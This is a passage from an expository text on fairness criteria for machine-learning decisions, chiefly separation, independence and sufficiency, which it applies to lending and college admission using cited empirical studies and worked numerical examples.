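Reich and Vijaykumar tested a version of the method on a national survey of American households. They had no loan records, so they predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities in 2016, using more than 1,800 pieces of information from two years earlier. They compared people with at most a secondary education to people with more. The simulated lender treated approving a non-payer as ten times as costly as refusing a payer, so it approved only people with a score above roughly 90%.

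This test equalized only the true positive rates, so it is evidence about equal opportunity, not full separation. In the table, the lender's loss is the average per applicant, where refusing one applicant who would have repaid counts as a loss of 1.

| Method | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more / less educated | False positive rate, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All information, no fairness condition | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% |
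| All information, calibrated score with equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% | 29.9% / 33.9% |
| Sensitive information left out, no fairness condition | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% |

Equalizing the true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. The rate rose by 6.6 percentage points for less educated payers and fell by 6.8 for more educated payers. Adding calibration did not increase the loss further, because the decisions were the same without it. The score's average squared error rose from 0.072 to 0.073.

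Leaving out sensitive information, a common way to try to make a model fair, did worse than the new method on almost every measure. The lender's loss was 11% higher, payers in both groups were less likely to get a loan, and their approval rates still differed by 8.5 points between the groups. It did better only on false positive rates, which were lower and slightly closer together. These results come from a single survey that used bills in place of loans, so the effects may differ in size in real lending.

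### What causes the default gap

All these calculations take the groups' repayment rates as fixed. If group B defaults more often, separation lets the lender approve fewer of its members, even if the difference results from past discrimination. Even an accurate record of defaults can reflect injustice. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that data often result from social and historical processes that disadvantage certain groups. Mitchell and colleagues call this "societal bias" and distinguish it from errors in the data.

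Groups may also default at different rates because their incomes differ. To make the income-based score described earlier satisfy separation, the lender must adjust it according to the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues compare this adjustment to affirmative action. But it makes up only for the lender's uncertainty about who will repay, not for the income gap itself, so a lender with perfect foresight would make no adjustment.

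The lender may cause part of the gap. Mitchell and colleagues point out that ability to repay can depend strongly on the terms of the loan. Suppose that 100 of group B's 300 defaulters fail to repay only because the lender charges their group a higher interest rate. On the same terms as group A, 80% of group B would repay, and a lender that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters would approve 68% of the group. By charging more, the lender lowers the approval rate to 62% and still satisfies separation.

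If a lender discourages reliable borrowers in group B from applying, the group's remaining applicants will have a higher default rate. Separation compares error rates only among people who applied, so a test of the lender's decisions will not detect the discouragement.

*Classification* accepts that separation is of no use when the outcome measures merit inadequately, but replies that the same objection applies to training a model on that outcome. If people cannot agree on a suitable outcome, it may be right to stop using such a model. Independence would remove the approval gap, but would not raise anyone's income or make a loan easier to repay. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering options besides approval and refusal, such as longer loans at lower interest. These could change the repayment rates themselves.

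## The argument that separation suits lending

Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation for credit scoring because of what each kind of mistake does to the applicant. They start from the goal they see behind American anti-discrimination law, which is that people in different groups should have an equal opportunity for financial well-being. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Groups differ in their default rates.
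2. A lender that refuses someone who would have repaid costs that person an opportunity.
3. A lender that approves someone who will default harms the borrower as well as itself.
4. A fair rule should therefore spread both kinds of error evenly across groups.
5. Separation does this, while independence and sufficiency do not, so separation suits lending best.

Kozodoi and colleagues do not state the fourth step outright, but the argument needs it to connect the costs of the errors to equal error rates. They also limit the argument to decisions like lending and say that separation would be inadequate where applicants always prefer one result, as in college admission.

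*Fair Models in Credit* (2023) and *The more the merrier* (2025) both adopt separation as the right criterion for credit because of this argument.

### Default rates and the cost of a refusal

American data support the claim that default rates differ. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit bureau records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. By age 25, 69% of Black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their credit report, compared with 31% of white people. The figure was 60% for people with parents in the bottom fifth of incomes and 15% for those with parents in the top fifth. Most of these late payments were on credit cards, student loans, and phone, utility or medical bills, so the figures are much higher than default rates on a typical new loan would be.

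Good payers in the lower-scoring groups also receive lower scores than good payers in other groups. Among people with no delinquency in the following four years, Black people scored on average 71 points lower than white people, and people with parents in the bottom fifth of incomes scored about 76 points lower than those with parents in the top fifth. A lender that applied one cutoff to everyone would therefore tend to refuse a larger share of the good payers in the lower-scoring groups.

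The harm from a refusal depends on what the applicant can get instead. It may be small if a competing lender offers similar terms. But Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores apply for credit more often, use more of the credit they have, and rely more on payday loans and other expensive substitutes. More than half of Black people who have a credit file have a score too low for a conventional mortgage. For them, a refusal can mean a worse loan or no loan.

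### A model of what loans do to borrowers

The claim that a bad loan harms the borrower is harder to test. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) built a simple model of it. In the model, borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default, while rejected applicants' scores stay the same. They then compare a group's average score before and after one round of lending.

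In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default removes 150. If an applicant repays with probability *p*, a loan changes their score on average by

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

which is zero when *p* is two thirds. Below that probability, a loan lowers the applicant's score on average.

The lender's break-even point is usually higher than the borrowers'. One of the simulated lenders loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it needs a repayment probability of 80%. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would gain 18.75 points on average from a loan that this lender expects to lose money on. If the lender relaxes its cutoff a little, it loses money but raises the group's average score. If it relaxes the cutoff too far, it also makes loans that lower scores on average, and those drops can eventually outweigh the gains. Liu and colleagues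 call a fall in the group's average score "active harm". In this model, a lender that simply maximizes profit never causes active harm as long as its break-even point is above the borrowers'.

In the running example, the model predicts that 560 members of group B gain 75 points each and 60 lose 150 each, which raises the group's average score by 33 points. Group A's average rises by 51 points because more of its members get loans and repay them. Both groups benefit and separation holds, but the gap between their average scores grows by 18 points.

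If the lender switches to independence, it approves another 120 people in group B to match group A's 74% approval rate. If half of them repay, group B's average gain falls from 33 points to 28.5, which is still better than no lending but worse than separation. Even approving everyone in group B would not cause active harm, because the group's 70% repayment rate is above two thirds. Active harm is possible only if a group has a lower repayment rate or the lender chooses borrowers worse than random selection would.

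### When a fairness rule lowers a group's scores

Independence and equal opportunity can both cause active harm if they lead the lender to approve too many people. This is most likely when the disadvantaged group is a small share of applicants. Approving fewer people in the large group would mean giving up many profitable loans, so the lender can meet either criterion more cheaply by leaving that group's cutoff almost unchanged and lowering the small group's until the rates match. If the small group's cutoff has to drop far enough below the borrowers' break-even point, that group's average score falls.

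Equal opportunity is usually safer than independence when the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but one is lower. Liu and colleagues prove that if repayment probability rises linearly with the score, and a further mild condition holds, then in some cases independence lowers the disadvantaged group's average score and equal opportunity raises it. But they also found cases with the opposite result, so neither criterion is always better.

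Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the group it is meant to protect. Suppose most of group B's repayers have excellent scores and most of its defaulters have very poor ones. A lender that maximizes profit may then approve a smaller share of group B than of group A overall, but a larger share of group B's repayers. To equalize the true positive rates, it might refuse some group B repayers it would otherwise have approved.

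Liu and colleagues simulated a population of 18% Black and 82% white applicants, using the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and colleagues.

| Lender's loss on a default, relative to its profit on a repaid loan | Lender's break-even repayment probability | Criteria that lower the Black group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | Independence |
| 10 times | 91% | None |

With the less cautious lender, equal opportunity changed the Black group's average score about as much as profit maximization did. The stricter lender rejects so many applicants who would benefit from a loan that a fairness rule can help more.

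These results depend on the assumption that repayment raises a credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. If default lowered it by only 75, the borrowers' break-even probability would drop to one half and more loans would count as helpful. The simulations also tested equal opportunity, and separation could have different effects.

Under the model, the lender could also protect borrowers more directly by choosing the cutoff that raises the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. This rule does not compare error rates across groups. Its weakness is that the lender needs a good estimate of how loans affect borrowers.

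### Effects on the lender's later business

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) extended the model to applicants who return for another loan after their scores have changed. They found that a fairer policy can eventually cost the lender less than a policy that initially looked more profitable.

A lender expects neither a profit nor a loss today on an applicant at its break-even point. If the applicant repays, their score rises and the lender can expect a profit on the next loan. If they default, their score falls and the lender refuses them next time, so it loses nothing more. Approving this applicant is therefore profitable on average over the two rounds, and so is approving people slightly below the break-even point. In tests on the 2003 scores, policies that gave fairness only a small weight did worse in the second round than at least one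 fairer policy, provided the lender counted only gains and losses on loans it had made.

But borrowers do not necessarily gain when the lender does. A lender that measures its success by accuracy can benefit when a borrower defaults, because someone with a much lower score is easier to classify next time. Valdrighi and colleagues also count only refusals as a direct burden on applicants, so a default affects their fairness measures only if it leads to a later refusal. Kozodoi and colleagues, by contrast, think a default can be worse for the customer than a refusal.

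### Evidence from real loans

Field studies show that loans to marginal applicants can help or harm. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a South African consumer lender that approved a random selection of the applicants it had narrowly rejected. The loans had an annual percentage rate of about 200%, yet the applicants chosen for approval did better than the others on a wide range of outcomes, including employment, income and having enough to eat. There was some evidence that the loans were also profitable, which suggests that a less strict cutoff would have been better for both the lender and its applicants.

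*Do Payday Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (Skiba and Tobacman, 2019) found harm from payday lending. It compared first-time applicants who scored just above an American payday lender's approval cutoff with those who scored just below it. These applicants were otherwise very similar, but approval increased filings for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which the debtor follows a court-approved repayment plan. Both studies involved very expensive credit, so the interest rate alone does not determine whether a loan helps.

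Evidence also supports Kozodoi and colleagues' claim that a bad credit record makes later borrowing harder. In *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) used the fact that American credit reports drop some bankruptcies after seven years and others after ten. When the bankruptcy record disappeared, people's credit scores rose and they borrowed more, but their employment and earnings did not change. This suggests that the record itself restricts access to credit but does not damage a person's working life.

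None of these studies isolates the effect of a loan on people who default. The South African experiment measured the average effect on everyone the lender was randomly assigned to approve, and most of the benefit may have gone to those who repaid. The lender cannot identify the people in the comparison group who would have defaulted, because they never got the loan. A defaulter might still be better off with the loan than without it. Someone who borrows to repair a car, keeps their job for a year and then misses the last payments has damaged their credit record but earned a year's wages.

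Easy approval does not always leave a group in a stronger position. Student loans are an example, since American lenders supply them to college students regardless of credit score. Bakker and colleagues report that Black people aged 35 to 42 were less likely than white people to have gone to college but owed more student debt in 2020, an average of $18,880 compared with $10,020. Missed student loan payments are among the main sources of early delinquency. This evidence is only correlational, and the loans may still have been worth taking.

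The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that some loans harm some borrowers, depending on the loan and the borrower's circumstances.

### From costly errors to equal error rates

Suppose that both errors do harm the applicant. It still does not follow that their rates should be equal across groups. Let *a* be the harm to a repayer whom the lender refuses, and *b* the harm to a defaulter whom it approves. If *r* is the group's repayment rate, the average harm per applicant is

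*r* × (1 − TPR) × *a* + (1 − *r*) × FPR × *b*

In the running example, the average harm is 0.18*a* + 0.02*b* for group A and 0.14*a* + 0.06*b* for group B. These are equal only if *a* and *b* are equal. If a default does four times as much harm as a refusal, the average harm is 0.26*a* in group A and 0.38*a* in group B. That is almost 50% higher for group B, although the lender satisfies separation perfectly. If a refusal does more harm than a default, group A is worse off.

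Kozodoi and colleagues object to independence because, if two groups have different repayment rates but the same chance of a loan, one group will have more defaults. The same happens under separation, where group B has 60 bad loans and group A has 20, and this weakens the case against independence. Independence might raise group B's number further, but only if the lender equalizes approval rates by approving more of group B. If it refused 120 more people in group A instead, group B's defaults would stay at 60.

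Separation also does not weigh the two kinds of harm against each other. A lender could approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group, or 95% of repayers and 60% of defaulters. In group B, the second policy would approve 105 more repayers and 120 more defaulters than the first. Both policies satisfy separation, but which is better depends on *a* and *b*. The claim that the criterion accounts for the different costs of errors is therefore misleading.

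Separation requires each of the two error rates to be equal across groups. A rule that equalized only the total number of mistakes could let a lender offset refusing people who would have repaid in one group against approving people who would default in the other. Separation prevents this, so nobody has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one default, which may be an advantage when people disagree about the answer.

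Other proposals compare the errors directly. *Fair Models in Credit* cites the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman, who argues that the ratio of false positives to false negatives matters morally and should ideally be equal across groups. Separation fails this test in the running example, where the lender approves one defaulter for every nine repayers it refuses in group A, and three for every seven in group B. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proposes assigning a value to each result for the people affected and judging fairness by how those values are distributed. This requires someone to estimate *a* and *b*, which may differ between groups.

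### A defence based on equality of opportunity

*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason for separation that does not rely on harm to defaulters. It uses the principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. More generally, people who are alike in everything we may hold them responsible for should have the same chances in life.

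To apply this to a prediction, Heidari and colleagues define a person's advantage as what the person receives minus what the person deserves. In lending, approval is worth 1 and refusal 0. Someone who would repay deserves 1, and someone who would default deserves 0.

| | Receives | Deserves | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer, approved | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Repayer, refused | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Defaulter, approved | 1 | 0 | +1 |
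| Defaulter, refused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The principle requires equally deserving people to have the same chance of each advantage in every group. It therefore implies separation, which means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The true positive rates must be equal because repayers must have the same chance of being refused a loan (an advantage of −1) in every group. The false positive rates must be equal because defaulters must have the same chance of being granted one (an advantage of +1).

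In this version an approved defaulter gets an undeserved benefit, whereas Kozodoi and colleagues regard the same loan as a harm. Changing the +1 to a negative number would not alter the conclusion, because the proof requires only that approval and refusal have different values for a defaulter. If a defaulter were no better or worse off with the loan, the principle would require only equal true positive rates, which is equal opportunity.

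The proof depends much more on the assumption that everyone with the same outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that the assumption can be wrong, because outcomes may reflect past injustice. They recommend separation in a given setting only after people have examined the assumption there.

There is good reason to doubt that separation suits lending. Two applicants may have identical finances and habits, yet one may default because their employer closes. Separation puts them in different classes because of something neither could control. Heidari and colleagues discuss a similar point about drunk driving. The law punishes drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they cause an accident, because which drivers cause one is largely a matter of luck.

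Where people grow up, which they do not choose, also affects whether they repay their debts. Bakker and colleagues compared children whose families moved between counties at different ages. Those who spent longer in places where people repay their debts were more likely to repay their own, even at the same adult income. In a later version of *Credit Access in the United States*, they estimate that childhood exposure explains around half of the difference in delinquencies between hometowns. Citing the research, Horwich (2026) reports in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* that growing up in Baltimore instead of Bergen County, New Jersey, changes the chance of having no delinquencies as an adult by 10 percentage points.

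Income and wealth explain at most 10% to 35% of the repayment gaps between groups, according to Bakker and colleagues, but the rest is not necessarily due to choice. Parents' credit scores strongly predict their children's repayment, even after controlling for both generations' income and wealth. Families may pass on habits and knowledge, or be able to help in an emergency.

Different views of what people deserve lead to different criteria. If all applicants are equally deserving, the same principle gives independence. Heidari and colleagues derive a form of sufficiency from a related theory of equality by assuming that predicted risk shows what a person deserves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) imagines a panel that decides that only people who will repay have a claim to benefit from a bank's decisions. The panel then compares only the men and women who repay, which is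 closer to equal opportunity.

The panel also prefers the rule that does most for the worse-off group, which avoids another problem with strict equality. If a lender approves 80% of repayers in one group and 70% in another, it can equalize the rates by refusing more people in the first group, which helps no applicant. Separation does not allow an inequality that makes the worse-off group better off, though Heidari and colleagues note that some egalitarians would.

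### The case against sufficiency

Kozodoi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring separation to sufficiency. One is that sufficiency allows lenders to refuse good applicants more often in one group than in another. This is true, but it favors separation only if equal error rates are what matters. A supporter of sufficiency could reply that separation allows approved borrowers to default at 2.7% in one group and 9.7% in another.

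Their other reason is that most machine learning models satisfy sufficiency without any special effort, if the group can be predicted from the other data. Requiring sufficiency would then leave current lending practice as it is, and they cite research that finds current practice unfair.

American credit scores do not fit this description. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of Black people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people became delinquent within four years. Enforcing sufficiency would therefore lower Black people's scores relative to white people's. Bakker and colleagues got similar results with other scoring methods, so they attribute the pattern to the information in credit files rather than one company's formula.

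Kozodoi and colleagues therefore have a different argument against sufficiency. Black people who repay already get lower scores than white people who repay, and correcting the scores to satisfy sufficiency would tend to widen that gap. But a lender would see that correction as removing an error from its risk estimates.

### Loans with different prices

In this argument, a lender either grants or refuses credit, but real lenders can also approve risky applicants and charge them more, which is called risk-based pricing.

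In the running example, the lender makes $18 on every good loan in both groups. Suppose instead that competition forces it to charge each group just enough to cover that group's defaults, while each default still costs $82. Group A's 20 bad loans cost $1,640, or $2.28 for each of its 720 good borrowers. Group B's 60 bad loans cost $4,920, or $8.79 for each of its 560 good borrowers. Good borrowers in group B pay almost four times as much as those in group A, even though the approval decisions satisfy separation.

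A single price of $5.13 would also cover all the losses. But group A's good borrowers would then pay $2.85 more than their own group's defaults cost, so a competitor could attract them with a lower price. The original lender would keep group B and have to charge it more. Separation can therefore be harder to maintain for prices in a competitive market than for one lender's approvals.

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, used American mortgage data to study how prices would change if lenders replaced traditional models of default with more accurate machine learning models. The new models would probably have increased approvals in every racial and ethnic group, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from them, and average prices for these borrowers could have risen. An auditor who looked only at approvals would see an improvement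 and miss any rise in prices.

The models might use the other data to reconstruct a borrower's race, or they might find more complicated relationships between those data and default. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the second explanation. Removing proxies for race would therefore not remove most of the price differences.

One could apply separation to interest rates by requiring the chance of each rate to be the same across groups among repayers, and also among defaulters. But unlike with a single type of loan, whether an applicant would repay can depend on the rate. The same person might repay a loan at 8% interest and default on it at 25%. With two possible rates, each applicant has two possible outcomes, and the lender observes at most one of them.

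How often the price changes the outcome is an empirical question. Bakker and colleagues think differences in credit terms probably do not cause the delinquency gaps that appear in people's early twenties, because mortgages and car loans play such a small part. Prices could matter more for the larger loans people take out later. Much recent research does not address the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues, for example, follow applicants through repeated decisions, but their lender can only approve or refuse.

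## Decisions where one result is always preferred, such as college admission

Kozodoi and colleagues exclude college admission from their case for separation because applicants always prefer to be admitted. Unlike a loan, a college place looks like a benefit to anyone who gets it, whether or not they graduate.

### The always-preferred condition

Mitchell and colleagues give several reasons for comparing decisions without regard to outcomes. One is that the people affected may prefer one decision to the other, whatever their own outcome would be. In that case, the decisions alone are enough to show how benefits and harms fall on each group, which favours independence as the criterion.

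Release from jail before trial is a published example of a decision where one result is always preferred, since defendants want to go home whether or not they would be rearrested. Lending is different because a borrower who defaults could end up with a lower credit score.

Kozodoi and colleagues cite the survey by Mitchell and colleagues for their remark about college admission. The 2020 version of the survey lists admission beside release from jail, but the published version does not mention it at that point. Mitchell and colleagues do not conclude in either version that separation is inadequate for such decisions. They even suggest that equal error rates might reflect the point of view of innocent defendants, who want the same chance of release as innocent defendants in other groups.

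Every defendant scored by COMPAS would rather have had a low risk score, and ProPublica still objected to the unequal error rates. A shared preference for one result therefore does not determine which criterion to use.

### Four hundred places for two groups

Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups, M and N, apply to a college with 400 places. Of these applicants, 700 in group M and 300 in group N would graduate, but the college cannot be sure which ones. In each group, it admits 36% of the applicants who would graduate and 4% of those who would not.

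| | Admitted, would graduate | Admitted, would not graduate | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group M | 252 of 700 | 12 of 300 | 264 |
| Group N | 108 of 300 | 28 of 700 | 136 |

Group M gets almost twice as many places even though separation holds. If a place is good for everyone, the 1,000 people in each group all want one, but their chances of getting it are 26.4% in group M and 13.6% in the other group. A supporter of separation would reply that future graduates have a 36% chance in either group.

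The college's 40 false positives are the admitted applicants who would not graduate. In lending, a false positive costs the lender money and may hurt the borrower. Here the 40 people gain a place and whatever they learn before they leave, while the college loses out, as do 40 future graduates who could have had those places. An equal false positive rate therefore gives people who would not graduate the same small chance of a benefit in both groups, but it doesn't protect anyone from a harmful decision.

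Independence would give each group 200 places, so group M would lose 64 and group N would gain 64. Suppose the college does this by raising group M's cutoff and lowering group N's. Of the 64 people who lose a place, 56 would have graduated, and of the 64 who gain one, 36 will graduate. The table compares the results with those of a lottery, which satisfies both criteria.

| | Places, M / N | True positive rate, M / N | False positive rate, M / N | Graduates |
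|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 264 / 136 | 36% / 36% | 4% / 4% | 360 |
| Independence | 200 / 200 | 28% / 48% | 1.3% / 8% | 340 |
| Lottery | 200 / 200 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 200 |

Requiring independence reduces the college's number of graduates by 20 in this example. It also gives applicants in group M who would graduate a much lower chance of admission than those in group N.

Equal numbers of places do not guarantee equal benefits either. The always-preferred condition says which decision people want, but not how much they gain from it. Let *v* be the value of a place to someone who would graduate and *w* its value to someone who would not. With *r* now standing for the share of a group who would graduate, the average gain per applicant is

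*r* × TPR × *v* + (1 − *r*) × FPR × *w*

If *v* and *w* are equal, this is *v* times the group's admission rate, so the decisions alone show how much each group benefits. Under independence, each group has 200 places, but if a place is worth 2 to a graduate and 1 to any other student, the total benefit is 396 for group M and 344 for group N. The argument for looking only at decisions therefore requires the gains to be about the same size as well as positive.

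### Whether later success gives a stronger claim

Hardt and colleagues seem to take the opposite view from Kozodoi and colleagues. When they introduce equal opportunity, they list "admission to a college" as an advantaged outcome, along with repaying a loan and receiving a promotion.

The conflict is less direct than it looks, because Hardt and colleagues list admission as the outcome to be predicted, not as the decision. Read literally, their example would make the decision an earlier step, such as whether a computer program passes an application to the admissions staff. Equal opportunity would then require that applicants whom the staff would admit have the same chance of getting past the program in every group. This test would treat the staff's choices as correct even if the staff were biased. Hardt and colleagues do not develop the example. The closer parallel to their loan case takes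 graduation as the outcome, so that applicants who would graduate have the same chance of a place in every group.

On that reading, both sides can agree that everybody wants a place, and they disagree only about whether people who would graduate have a stronger claim to one than people who would not. If they do, group M has more people with a strong claim, and it is not unjust for the group to get more places. If all applicants have an equal claim, giving 264 places to group M and 136 to the other group divides something good unequally.

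A college exists to educate people, and it largely wastes a place on a student who leaves after a term. But applicants do not control everything that decides whether they graduate. Heidari and colleagues found that separation assumes people with the same outcome are equally deserving, which is a strong assumption to make about 17-year-olds. Kannan, Roth and Ziani (2018), in *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action*, note that groups can differ widely in preparation by the end of high school because of unequal primary education, family support and enrichment activities.

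Researchers on educational and employment testing had this argument long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when tests for jobs and college places came under scrutiny in the United States. In 1973 Nancy Cole defined fair selection as an equal true positive rate in every group, now called equal opportunity. In 1976 Petersen and Novick considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, now called separation. Cole, Petersen and Novick were writing about selection tests, about forty years before Hardt and colleagues' paper.

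Robert Thorndike had proposed another rule that also gives weight to success, under which the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. In the example, group M would get 280 places and group N would get 120, a wider gap than under separation.

The testing researchers never agreed on a criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Petersen and Novick defined several only to explore them, and concluded that group parity was not workable in practice. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "Values are implicit in the models" and that researchers needed to deal with them explicitly. Cole found in 2001 that decades of research had produced no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. Their experience suggests that more statistical work will not settle the premise about claims.

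### A fixed number of places

A lender can usually approve one more good applicant without refusing another, but a college with 400 places cannot. Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia study separation under such a limit in *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*, and note that a bank with a finite amount to lend also faces one.

The limit ties the two error rates together. The example has 1,000 future graduates and 1,000 other applicants in all, so filling exactly 400 places under separation requires

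1,000 × TPR + 1,000 × FPR = 400

or TPR + FPR = 40%. Gölz and colleagues draw this as a straight line across the plot of error rates. The best rule that satisfies separation is the point on the line with the highest true positive rate that the college can reach in every group. In the example, that rate can never exceed 40%. Even with perfect foresight, the college would have to turn away 600 people who would graduate.

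As a result, perfect foresight doesn't guarantee separation for a college, though it does for a lender with no limit on its lending. A college with perfect foresight could fill all 400 places with future graduates from group M. Nobody it admitted would drop out, but the true positive rates would be 57% for group M and 0% for group N. To satisfy separation, it would have to choose among equally good applicants to give 280 places to group M and 120 to group N.

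Gölz and colleagues also test whether separation is compatible with three principles from the theory of fair division:

- If more places become available, nobody's chance of a place should fall. Separation can meet this principle at no extra cost.
- If some applicants leave and take their allocations with them, rerunning the rule should give everyone else the same allocation as before. The only rule that satisfies both this principle and separation gives everyone an equal chance, which is a lottery.
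- If some applicants drop out and leave their places behind, nobody who remains should have a lower chance. No rule can combine this with separation and still guarantee any fixed fraction of the successes that the best separation rule would achieve.

The third principle matters to colleges because some students always go elsewhere. A college that wanted to restore equal error rates after a withdrawal might have to cut another student's financial aid, which would be hard to justify to that student. A college that doesn't require separation avoids this problem, and if it admits applicants in order of how likely they are to graduate, it satisfies all three principles.

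Some colleges choose applicants as a group instead of ranking them one by one. Dong, Garg and Dean (2026), in *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable*, give the example of a music department that wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists and fills any spare places with bassists. If one more cellist applies, the department may admit that cellist and a violinist it would otherwise have rejected, in place of two bassists. In data from New York City's high school admissions, models trained on one pool of applicants became less accurate as the pool changed. Whether such a department wrongly rejected the violinist depends on who else applied, which makes errors harder to define.

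### No agreed measure of success

A loan contract defines default, even if lenders draw the line at different points. A college has several possible outcomes to choose from, since it may want its students to graduate, get good grades, do original research or become doctors in places that lack them. Mitchell and colleagues warn against narrowing the goals of higher education to the future grades of admitted students. The choice affects the result of the test, because the same 400 admissions could have equal error rates when the outcome is graduation and unequal ones when it is a grade average above some level.

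The outcome may also be biased. Early work by T. Anne Cleary found little evidence that the SAT, an American admissions test, predicted college grades unfairly for black students. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, larger studies later found that it overpredicted their grades. This could mean that the test favours black students, but Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the test could instead be biased against them, and college grading even more so. In that case, the bias in grades would distort the results of a separation test that used them as the outcome.

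Some economists use a different standard, under which a college is fair if it admits everyone whose expected performance is above the same cutoff. *Are University Admissions Academically Fair?* (Bhattacharya, Kanaya and Stevens, 2012) applied this standard to a popular degree course at a selective British university. Men and women had almost the same chance of getting in, and so did applicants from state and private schools, so independence nearly held for both comparisons. But men and private school applicants had to meet a higher standard of expected performance. The method assumes that applicants with better exam results also tend to look better to admissions tutors in ways that researchers cannot observe, and the paper presents evidence for this.

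Independence clearly fails this standard in the example above. The 64 people in group M who lose their places had an 87.5% chance of graduating on average, while the 64 people in group N who replace them have a 56% chance. Separation can fail it too, because it may require different cutoffs for different groups.

### Effects on later hiring

Employers can also learn something about a student from their admission. In the model by Kannan and colleagues, each student has an ability that nobody observes directly. The college sees an exam score, which equals ability plus random error, and uses it to decide whom to admit. Admitted students then receive grades, which also measure ability with some error. An employer estimates a student's ability from their grades, group and college, and hires the student if the estimate is high enough.

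Suppose the college uses one exam cutoff for everyone. Two students of equal ability then have the same chance of admission, whatever their group. This satisfies separation with ability as the outcome, but it does not ensure equal treatment in hiring. If one group has lower average ability at the time of application, its admitted students will also have lower average ability, because exam scores measure ability imperfectly. An employer who knows this will require better grades from that group, so two equally able graduates of the same college can need different grades to get the same job.

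In the admission example, 95% of group M's students and 79% of group N's would graduate under separation, compared with 98% and 72% under independence. The gap is wider under independence, where the college gives the groups equal numbers of places, so employers would have more reason to treat the groups differently.

Changing the exam cutoffs does not solve the problem in the model. If grades are informative and employers have different hiring standards, the only admission rule that gives equally able students the same chance of being hired is to admit nobody. The college can equalize these chances if it uses a high enough common cutoff and keeps its grades secret, as several leading business schools do.

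These results depend on a model in which education does not make anyone more able, exams and grades are unbiased, and employers care only about expected ability. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications but expect the impossibility results to hold in more realistic models. If college improves its students, a college place has a value that the model leaves out.

### Whether admission is always a benefit

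A result can be "preferred" in the sense that people want it when the decision is made, or in the sense that it turns out to be better for them. In the first sense, lending also meets the condition that one result is always preferred, since people who will default have also applied for a loan. In the second sense, a loan can fail the condition, but so can a college place, since a student who borrows to pay the fees and leaves without a degree still has the debt.

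Critics of affirmative action have argued that admission can do harm in another way. According to the "mismatch hypothesis", applicants who get into a selective university with lower test scores than their classmates would do better at a less selective one. This could be tested in California, where voters passed Proposition 209 in 1996, ending race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities from the 1998 intake. Before the ban, in 1994 and 1995, black, Hispanic and Native American applicants to Berkeley within a certain range of grades and test scores were 80 percentage points more likely to get in than others with the same record.

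Bleemer (2021), in *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209*, linked everyone who applied to the University of California as a freshman between 1994 and 2002 to their later education and wages. The study compares how outcomes changed for minority applicants with how they changed for academically similar white and Asian applicants. Minority applicants moved to less selective colleges after the ban. If mismatch had been holding them back, they should have done better there. They did worse:

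- Among those in the lowest quarter by grades and test scores, the share who earned a bachelor's degree fell by 4.3 percentage points.
- The share of all minority applicants who earned a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics fell by 1.0 point.
- Average wages between the ages of 24 and 34 were 5% lower. Hispanic applicants accounted for this drop, and Bleemer found no evidence of a fall for black applicants.

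Many applicants would have gone to the same college with or without the ban, so the effect on those who had to go elsewhere was probably much larger than these averages.

There is also evidence for mismatch. *Affirmative action and university fit* reports that minority graduation rates at the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban. It attributes 18% of the rise, or about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses, since some campuses are better at graduating less prepared students. But a university's graduation rate can also rise because it admits different students. Bleemer argues that earlier studies of the ban had too little applicant data to separate such changes from the effect of affirmative action. Bleemer's study largely avoids this problem by following applicants wherever they enrolled, so its results are the better guide to what happened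 to the people who lost their places.

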